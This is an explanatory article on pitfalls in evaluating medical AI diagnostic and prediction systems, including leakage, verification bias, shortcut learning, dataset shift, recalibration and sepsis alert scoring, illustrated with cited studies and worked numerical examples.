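Many studies treat hospital billing codes as the correct diagnosis. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide from October 2025, warns that coders usually assign these codes after discharge and for payment. A code may be missing or exaggerated, or may stand for a condition that doctors only considered. Studies of images often rely on expert opinion. In some of the studies covered by *Deep Learning in Diagnosis of Dental Anomalies and Diseases*, that opinion came from only one person, or from a researcher with no expert involved.

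Errors in the reference standard can make a system look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 people have lung cancer and a program finds 80 of the tumours on X-rays. The reference standard is one radiologist's reading of the same X-rays. If the radiologist misses the same 20 faint tumours as the program, their results match in every case, and the program's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%.

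Suppose a program and a radiologist each find 80 of 100 tumours, and a study treats the radiologist's readings as the correct answers. If their errors are unrelated, the program finds 64 of the radiologist's 80 cases. This gives the correct sensitivity of 80%, but the program's other 16 finds count as false alarms even though the tumours are real. Unrelated errors therefore tend to make a program look less accurate than it is. Shared errors make it look more accurate, and they are likely when both rely on the same image or when the program learned from labels supplied by similar radiologists. Using a biopsy or a later scan as the reference helps because it adds new information.

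Study methods inflate accuracy most when the reference standard contains the system's own inputs, a fault known as incorporation bias. *Label leakage unmasked*, a June 2026 audit of autism screening models, describes two public datasets with this fault. They contain answers to short questionnaires, the Q-CHAT-10 and the AQ-10, and a scoring rule turns those same answers into the label the model has to predict. A model that receives the answers could reach 100% accuracy just by learning the rule, even if no one had checked whether the people in the data are autistic.

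When some inputs overlap with the definition of the outcome, the remedy is to remove them and test the system again. *Explainable machine learning for diagnosing severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia in children*, an August 2026 study, includes an analysis without the clinical signs, imaging findings and biomarkers that overlapped with its definition of severe disease.

### Confirming only the flagged cases

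Doctors rarely biopsy people who seem healthy, so a study may have a firm diagnosis only for those whom the system flagged. This causes verification bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have cancer, and a program flags 70 of them along with 90 of the 900 others:

| What the researchers do | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 70% | 90% |
| Biopsy all flagged people and one in ten of the rest, and analyse only those | 96% | 47% |
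| Biopsy flagged people only, and count everyone else as healthy | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, the researchers biopsy only three of the 30 missed cancers, so the program appears to have missed only three. Specificity falls sharply because most of the healthy people the program correctly did not flag drop out of the analysis. The third row is more likely to mislead readers because nothing in it looks wrong. PPV is 44% in all three rows because it is calculated only from flagged people, all of whom had a biopsy.

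Researchers can't always avoid this, but they can follow unflagged people for a year or two or look them up in a cancer registry. Depending on the specialty, 80% to 85% of the 279 imaging studies had a high or unclear risk of bias from patient flow and timing. Much of this was because many papers were unclear about whether all patients had the same reference standard.

### Letting answers leak into the model

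Data leakage occurs when a model learns from the test data, or from facts that would not yet exist when a clinician needed the prediction. The simplest form is testing a model on the same cases used to train it. Three of the 37 studies of clinicians did this, and three more didn't report clearly whether the training and test cases were separate.

Splitting data into training and test sets by image instead of by person can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring ones look nearly alike. If researchers shuffle the slices before dividing them, nearly identical images of the same person end up in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising the person. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, a review from March 2026, notes that many studies in its field did not report whether they had kept each participant's data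 in only one set.

Leakage also occurs when a model uses information recorded after the time of its prediction. Coders finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict events during the same hospital stay relies on information that no doctor could have had at the time. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, a study from December 2025, gives the example of using a code for brain death to predict death in hospital. MIMIC, the public intensive care database used for many of the models in the previous section, carries an explicit warning against using codes in this way.

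How much difference does leakage make? Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, only one of them medical. Each pair used the same data, split and type of model, once with a leak and once without:

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its outcome rate, calculated on all the data | +0.024 |
| Choosing the best inputs on all the data | +0.019 |
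| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 |
| Rescaling measurements using all the data | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values using all the data | −0.001 |

The first mistake involves converting categories to numbers. A model can't do arithmetic on the name of a hospital ward, so researchers may replace the name with the share of that ward's patients who had the disease. If a ward has only two patients and one is in the test set, that patient's own outcome counts for half of the share, which leaks part of the answer to the model. Sharma used a category with no real connection to the outcome, so any gain had to come from this leak. In a follow-up with one type of model, the gain was 0.059 with about two cases per category and 0.006 with fifty.

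On average, each of these leaks adds less than the 0.037 that intensive care models lost at a new hospital, but on one dataset the first mistake added almost 0.10. Sharma also expects some real leaks to be far larger than these controlled ones. That seems right, since a code for brain death reveals much more than a ward average does.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) suggests a bigger effect in medical research. Five studies with little leakage reported an average accuracy of 80%, and the review estimates that leakage inflates accuracy by 6% to 24%. This evidence is weaker than Sharma's because five studies is a small group and the review compares different models on different data, so leakage may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

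Leakage can also distort meta-analyses. According to *bioLeak* (2026), a paper introducing software to detect leakage, van de Mortel and van Wingen reported in 2025 that practices that can cause leakage were common enough in psychiatric brain imaging to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Researchers who try every threshold on the test patients and report the best one are fitting the system to those patients. Sharma puts this practice in the group of highest concern, along with using all the data to choose inputs.

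Choosing the threshold that works best on the test patients makes even a useless program look better. If a program gives random scores, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% on average at any threshold fixed in advance. If researchers instead pick the threshold with the highest total, that total averages about 117% with 20 sick and 20 healthy test patients, and 106% with 200 of each. The median test set in Nagendran and colleagues' review had 337 cases, so the gain would be modest in a typical study of that kind, but in a small study it could make a useless program look promising.

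AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so this fault doesn't affect it. But it can still be too high if researchers calculate it on data they used to adjust the model, a broader problem that the dental review also found in some studies.

### Reporting only the good results

A research team can build many models and publish only the best. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs of this in 306,888 AUROC values and confidence limits from abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A chart of how often each value occurs should be smooth, but there were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. Researchers commonly use these arbitrary thresholds to label a model acceptable, excellent or outstanding.

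The pattern more likely comes from what researchers do before they submit a paper than from journals' preference for impressive results, because White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact. Researchers may try hundreds of combinations of inputs, drop patients the model fits poorly, or repeat the random split of the data until the result looks good. Some do so believing it is standard practice.

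The surplus is thousands of values out of about 214,000, excluding confidence limits, so it directly affects only a small share of published results. But the method can't detect when someone has nudged a model's score from 0.82 to 0.87, because that change doesn't cross a threshold. White and colleagues think such practices explain part of the drop in accuracy in external validation, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to new patients.

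Some studies are never published, and the effect of their absence is harder to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Overnight Pulse Oximetry*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, modelled what would happen if up to 40% of studies were unpublished. The pooled AUC fell only from 0.902 to 0.877, but sensitivity fell from 81.5% to 74.4% in its worst scenario, or about seven more missed cases for every hundred patients with sleep apnea.

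Reviewers also plot results against their precision and check whether the plot is lopsided. Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, found no lopsidedness among externally validated models. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a May 2026 review of models that predict whether facial pain will return after surgery, reports a very lopsided plot and attributes it to publication bias or small studies.

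That second result may not mean much. The sign of the test statistic indicates that less precise studies had lower AUROCs, but if poor results were missing, those studies would normally have higher ones. An AUROC close to 1 also has a small standard error for purely mathematical reasons, and this alone can make the plot lopsided.

Researchers are also selective when they write up their results. In Nagendran and colleagues' review, 61 of 81 abstracts described the software as at least comparable to clinicians, but only nine added that prospective trials were still needed. In seven papers, researchers suggested that doctors could now use the program, but they had tested only two of the seven programs prospectively in a real clinic.

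### How often reviewers find these faults

Böhnke, Varghese and colleagues (2022) cover decision support most directly in *Reporting quality and risk of bias*. They assessed 158 studies of the diagnostic accuracy of CDSSs, published from January 2016 to May 2021. They used QUADAS-2 to assess bias and checked reporting against *STARD 2015*, a list of 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include.

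Most of the studies were of middling quality. The weakest areas included participant selection, flow and timing, and blinding (whether the people who judged the diagnosis were kept unaware of the system's answer, and vice versa). Many papers also lacked details such as a registration or protocol, so readers can't tell whether researchers changed their plans after seeing the data.

Quality did not improve over those five years, and Böhnke and colleagues saw no apparent benefit from policies that require authors to follow reporting guidelines. Multidisciplinary teams did better overall. Since 79% of the studies concerned systems in early development, the findings are less informative about mature products.

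Böhnke and colleagues used two checklists because good reporting does not guarantee good methods. In *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria*, an older review of ordinary medical tests, more than 90% of the studies reported how they had carried out the reference test, but fewer than 25% did so adequately and clearly.

Other reviews give overall ratings. Nagendran and colleagues used PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models that also asks whether there were enough patients and whether researchers corrected for fitting the model too closely to its data. Lei and colleagues used a 2025 extension of it for AI and rated the building and the testing of each model separately:

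| Studies | Checklist | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning against experts, medical images | PROBAST | 58 of 81 (72%) |
| Clinicians with and without software, medical images | QUADAS-2 | 28 of 37 (76%) in at least one area |
| Sepsis mortality models, building the model | PROBAST+AI | 64 of 84 (76%) |
| Sepsis mortality models, testing the model | PROBAST+AI | 50 of 76 (66%) |

None of the 37 studies of clinicians had a low risk of bias in all four areas. Two common reasons were that researchers had not selected patients consecutively or at random, and that the clinicians they tested lacked information they would normally have.

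Lei and colleagues provide more recent evidence, from a search up to July 2025, on models that predict death in people who already have sepsis rather than diagnose it. Only 11 of the 84 studies they reviewed combined development, internal validation and external validation. AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.99 in internal validation, while the pooled AUROC for externally validated models was 0.79.

### From risk of bias to actual error

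A high-risk rating means that a study's methods could have distorted its result, but it doesn't establish whether they did or by how much. Under the rules that Lei and colleagues applied, one answer of "no" or "probably no" puts a whole area at high risk, so a trivial flaw can lead to the same rating as one that invalidates the result. The effects of such flaws varied widely in Sharma's comparisons. Rescaling measurements on all the data breaks the rules but made practically no difference, while another breach of the same principle added almost 0.10 on one dataset.

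According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology*, reviewers may rate a well-designed study as at high risk of bias simply because the paper gives too little information. Some methodological faults also lower apparent accuracy, as partial biopsies lowered specificity in the cancer example.

On balance, errors in study methods seem to make systems look more accurate than they are. *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature* cites evidence that weaker studies of diagnostic tests are more likely to overestimate accuracy than rigorous ones. That supports general caution about this literature, but it doesn't show how far off any particular result is. Measuring that requires repeating the test with the fault removed and everything else unchanged, which Sharma could do with public datasets but a hospital usually can't.

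Better methods may explain some of the childhood cataract program's lower accuracy in its randomised trial, which Nagendran and colleagues rated at low risk of bias except for blinding. But the trial also involved different children from the earlier study, and new patients can reduce a system's accuracy even when both studies are sound.

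## What changes between the data a system was built on and the patients it meets?

Even a sound study describes only the patients who took part in it. Another hospital will have different patients, scanners and practices, and the same hospital will have changed a few years later. Researchers call this data shift, or dataset shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes it as a mismatch between the people whose data were used to build a model and the people the model should benefit.

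### Three kinds of data shift

A model estimates P(Y given X), the share of patients with inputs X who have disease Y. The inputs might be a patient's age and temperature or the pixels of a scan. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease.

The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes when a system meets a different range of patients or images. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural practices. The poor images that a retinal program received in Thai eye clinics are another case. If rural patients are as likely to be ill as city patients with the same results, the model's predicted risks remain correct for the kinds of patients whose risks it learned well. Calibration suffers mainly for kinds of patients that were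 rare in the training data. AUROC can rise or fall, depending on how many of the new patients are easy to classify, and PPV changes with the mix of patients.

Sometimes only P(Y), the proportion of patients who have the disease, changes. For example, fewer patients have influenza in July than in January. If influenza causes the same symptoms in both months, a program built on January's patients to recognise it from symptoms will rank July's patients equally well, so AUROC, sensitivity and specificity won't change. But its predicted risks will be too high for everybody, and its PPV will fall.

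A change in P(Y given X) means the same findings now point to a different diagnosis. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction. A patient with a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organs could meet the old definition but not the new one. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. Such a change can damage ranking, calibration and PPV at once.

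Changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y given X) overlap. Prevalence, P(Y), is the average of P(Y given X) over all patients, so it can't change unless P(X) or P(Y given X) changes too. When researchers speak of a change in P(Y), they usually mean that sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, but their proportions differ. By Bayes' theorem, every patient's odds of disease then change by the same factor, which makes the error easy to correct.

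A hospital's patients usually differ from a system's development data in more than one way. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a program whose F1 score, a combined measure of sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training data but only 27.9% of the hospital's test set. If sensitivity and PPV were equal in development, and the development test set had the same share of abnormal X-rays as the training data, the lower share at the hospital would by itself reduce F1 to about 0.74, which accounts for about half the fall. Other differences may explain the rest. Many of the missed cases had rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in just 0.46% of the training images, and the hospital's radiologists had clinical information that the program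 lacked.

### Shortcut learning

A model can do well on X-rays without learning what disease looks like. If the disease is much more common at one hospital than another, the model can often guess the diagnosis by recognising the hospital. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on signs of the hospital, scanner or ward that happen to go with the disease in its training data.

The best-known demonstration is from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained the same type of model on one or both of the first two collections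 and measured AUROC on images it had not seen:

| Training data | Same source | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Zech and colleagues tested a model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Within each hospital, it performed about as well as the models trained on one hospital, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It seemed far better on the combined test set, mostly because that test also compared patients across hospitals. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that set were from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five of the other images. A rule that ignored the X-ray and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861.

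The model could have used such a rule, since a similar network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). A model trained and tested at a single hospital could therefore still rely on shortcuts.

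To check whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from either hospital and the same overall share of pneumonia. Only the division of cases between the hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
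| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did in internal validation and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, in which the hospitals differed in many ways at once. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the software that labelled the images counted a report as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but all four unbalanced collections gave lower results there than the balanced one.

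Later researchers have tried to remove shortcuts during training. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output did not depend on whether the X-ray was taken from front to back or back to front. Staff often choose the front-to-back view for people too ill to stand, so a model can use the view as a clue to the diagnosis. The new model did better than a standard one at outside hospitals. This method works only for shortcuts developers have thought of. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points to auditing tools such as G-AUDIT, which search for suspicious correlations linked to the institution.

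External validation won't expose a shortcut that also works at the other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled as collapsed lung also show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at any hospital that uses chest tubes, but miss emergency patients who don't have one yet.

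### Local habits in the record

Health records contain similar shortcuts because they document what staff did as well as the patient's condition. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes how an algorithm can learn to associate the order itself with sepsis and become less accurate when a new policy makes the test more common.

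Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A model that flags everyone with a lactate order, whatever the result, has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 47%. The hospital then starts testing everyone with a fever, which means 95 of the patients with sepsis and 450 of the others now have lactate orders. Specificity falls to 50% and PPV to 17%, although the patients are the same. Even before the new policy, the model was of little use because it mostly flagged people whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

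The meaning of missing data can also change. If doctors skip a test for patients who look well, a blank field is a sign of good health, but only while they keep skipping it for that reason. At another hospital, a blank may mean that the laboratory doesn't offer the test.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found evidence that changes in testing can make a model less accurate. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) and BNP tests (for heart failure) changed, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The BNP change also came with a drop of 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. The study examined many groups of patients,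 so the largest drops are probably partly due to chance. No data shift followed when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, with a more sensitive one, although Finlayson and colleagues had listed that replacement as a typical cause of problems.

Diagnoses also depend on local custom. Finlayson and colleagues note that recorded sepsis rose when hospitals' payments for treating it changed. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study of two German hospitals, found that recorded delirium increased as staff made more effort to recognise it. The study also excluded "leaking features", including laboratory tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. Excluding these inputs makes a model less dependent on local habits, but someone with clinical knowledge has to find them, and some may carry real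 information.

### Drift over time

Developers train a model on past patients, but hospitals keep changing afterwards. New equipment alters measurements, and an update to the record software can change the definition of an input without anyone noticing. New treatments also change patients' outcomes. Statins, for example, prevent some heart attacks, so a cardiovascular model trained before they were common will overestimate risk.

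Epidemics cause the most abrupt changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because of false alarms. COVID-19 had made fever a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, a change in P(Y given X). The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in alerts from the same model across four health systems, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned surgery.

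Slower changes are easier to miss, particularly for a hospital that monitors only AUROC. In the German study, researchers trained models on older records and tested them on later years. These are the results for sepsis at the smaller, general hospital:

| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 17.2% |

Staff received 45% more alerts, although the ranking and the prevalence had changed little. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV could have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer records with more observations per patient. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, the alert rate for sepsis stayed near 13%.

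The study, most of whose authors worked for the software company Dedalus, concludes that clinical usefulness did not decline, because net benefit did not change significantly. That conclusion depends heavily on the alert threshold. The sepsis alert fired at a risk of 2.67%, which means accepting about 36 false alarms for each true one. At that threshold, an extra five false alarms per hundred patients reduce net benefit by only about 0.0015, even though a nurse would notice the extra alarms every day.

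Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium at the general hospital but not for acute kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because they identified kidney injury from blood results and the other two conditions from discharge codes, which are more likely to change with coding policy.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* uses a simulation to test a model of emergency admissions, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, on the following six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the training data, so it understates the error to expect on new patients. But a bed forecast adds up every patient's predicted risk, so it can be badly wrong even when the model still ranks patients well,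 which is what AUROC measures.

### When a system changes its own data

An alert that works also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in intensive care, 40 of whom would die without extra treatment. Staff act on the flags and save 20 of the 40. Only 20 patients die, so the model's PPV appears to be 20%, although it correctly flagged 40.

Retraining on that record makes the problem worse. The new model estimates a 20% risk of death for patients like these, so if the hospital's threshold is 30%, it stops flagging them. Staff who had relied on the flag may then give the extra treatment less often, and deaths would rise again.

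Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. In another scenario, a hospital built a model to predict death after a kidney injury model had already influenced care, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity as a result. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

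These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how well the treatment works and how often staff follow the advice, with no effect if they ignore the alerts. But the problem already exists in practice in Scotland, where general practitioners can see a score that predicts emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may act on the existing version's predictions, which affects the data available for building and testing the next version.

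In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid advises health systems to track the patients whom predictions have affected. Without such a log, nobody can tell a false alarm from a correct warning that led staff to prevent a death.

### Recalibration

The simplest repair is to correct the predicted risks and leave the rest of the model alone. Many models add weighted inputs to a constant, the intercept, to get the logarithm of a patient's odds of disease. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. Changing the intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which is exactly the correction needed when only the prevalence of disease, P(Y), has changed.

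Suppose a hospital tries a pneumonia model on 1,000 of its own patients. The predicted risks add up to 180 cases, but only 68 patients have pneumonia. The hospital lowers the model's intercept until the predictions also add up to 68. In this example, it has to subtract 1.386, which divides every patient's predicted odds by four (e^1.386 ≈ 4). A predicted risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

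| Original risk | Patients | Cases predicted before | New risk | Cases predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 2.7% | 21.6 |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 14.3% | 21.4 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | | 68.0 |

Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC stays the same. At a threshold of 30% risk, the hospital flagged 200 patients before recalibration and flags 50 after it. Assuming the new risks are right, PPV rises from 23% to 50%, but sensitivity drops from 68% to 37%. The hospital could have achieved the same result by raising the threshold on the old scores, but recalibration also gives clinicians a percentage they can read as the patient's actual risk.

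Changing the intercept can correct the total number of predicted cases but leave the predictions for some groups of patients wrong, for instance if most of the 68 cases were among the patients with the lowest scores. The hospital would then have to re-estimate the weights as well. It also needs enough local cases with reliable diagnoses. Changing the intercept cannot fix a model that has learned to recognise a scanner.

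### Retraining and drift detection

Retraining on local data can correct the ranking too. In the emergency admissions simulation, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better (0.892). *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* mentions a proposal to retrain or recalibrate every year. The right interval probably depends on how fast the hospital changes.

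Training on more data can make a model less accurate at some hospitals. In Toronto, a model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not work as well at academic ones. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 for both types. But the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned it on more data from community hospitals. Training for too long on recent patients also made the model lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

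Training a model on local data doesn't make its accuracy uniform across hospitals. The second version of the Epic sepsis model is trained on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Some of that range may reflect how hard it was to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, which retraining can't change.

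Hospitals have little research to guide them on when and how to retrain a system. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic researchers concentrate on building new models and rarely treat maintenance as scholarship. Regulation is another obstacle. Subasri and colleagues found that current rules don't clearly define which parts of a system may change after authorisation.

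Drift detection is meant to alert a hospital when it needs to act. Diagnoses and deaths take time to enter the record, so Subasri and colleagues instead tested whether the model's outputs for the past 14 days differed from its outputs for earlier patients by more than chance. They found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but the 14-day comparison detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Updating the model when the test detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals.

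Such a detector can raise a false alarm, because patients may change in ways that don't harm accuracy. It can also miss a serious problem. If a new guideline redefines sepsis but the patients stay the same, the system's inputs and outputs don't change, and only comparing its predictions with new diagnoses will reveal the errors. Practical experience with these detectors is also limited. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports good results in simulations with 186,266 retinal images, but recommends testing the method on real shifts from a deployed product before using it in live monitoring.

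Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians help detect these changes. They propose a committee to oversee the hospital's systems, an easy way for staff to report predictions that seem wrong, and a trial run with predictions hidden from clinicians before the hospital uses a model in a new setting.

### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Some models keep their accuracy elsewhere without retraining. Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a deep-learning model that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the model was trained on data from 42,000 inpatient stays and that its inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, medication and earlier illnesses. Several of those inputs depend on what staff choose to measure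 or prescribe, so the model might be expected to do badly in a hospital where staff make different choices.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system, during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. AUROC was strong, ranging from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, which shows that a model from a large academic hospital can rank patients well in a community system. By contrast, another US-trained model's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67 when researchers applied it in Berlin.

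As with the intensive care models that improved at a new hospital, the high AUROC may be partly due to the mix of patients, since emergency departments see many people with sprains and cuts. The area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.177 and 0.252, which suggests a low PPV. A hospital that adopted the model because of its AUROC should still expect most alerts to be false at many of the thresholds it might choose.

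## Why can the same sepsis alert look excellent in one analysis and poor in another?

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports that it affects nearly 1.7 million people a year in the United States and kills about 270,000. The paper cites research that linked each hour's delay in treating septic shock, the most severe form, to a 3.6% to 9.9% rise in mortality. Hospitals therefore want a warning before the condition is obvious.

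Sepsis software recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay. The Epic Sepsis Model does so every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days gets 288 scores. An evaluator has to reduce these scores to a few figures, and researchers disagree about how to do it. At one group of hospitals near Boston, the same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.86, 0.62 or 0.53, depending on the method.

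### Deciding when sepsis began

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers work out the time of onset from the health record afterwards. Most use the 2016 Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both a suspected infection and new organ damage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of four US health systems, counted an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered a body fluid culture and the patient started antibiotics at around the same time, receiving at least two doses. It defined organ damage as a rise of two or more points in the SOFA score, which grades how well the major organs are working.

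This definition depends partly on what doctors did, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would be counted as not having it. An alert can also influence its own evaluation. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct.

Even when researchers agree on the time of onset, they still have to decide which scores to judge. A high score ten minutes before onset is too late to help much, and one three days before may be a coincidence. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so there is no obvious time to check their scores.

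### Three ways to score repeated predictions

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study from Berlin, describes three common ways to evaluate a sepsis model. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, from a set time before sepsis onset. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score before onset, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never develops sepsis. Continuous evaluation uses every score and checks whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

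In an invented example, a program scores three patients every hour and raises an alert when a score is 30 or above. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 9, and patients B and C never do.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 18 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 23 | 36 | 50 |
| Patient B | 45 | 41 | 37 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| Patient C | 10 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

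Suppose the fixed-horizon evaluation uses the scores of A, B and C at hour 5, four hours before A's onset. Suppose the continuous evaluation counts an alert as correct if sepsis follows within four hours. A's last four scores then count as cases, and the other 20 scores, including A's first four, count as non-cases.

| Method | Scores compared | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 26 against 35 and 13 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
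| Peak score | 50 against 45 and 15 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| Continuous | 4 scores against 20 | 0.79 | 50% | 29% |

The program is useless by the first method and ranks patients perfectly by the second. In continuous evaluation, 63 of the 80 possible pairs are in the right order. B's long run of high scores counts as one false alarm under the peak-score method but five in continuous evaluation.

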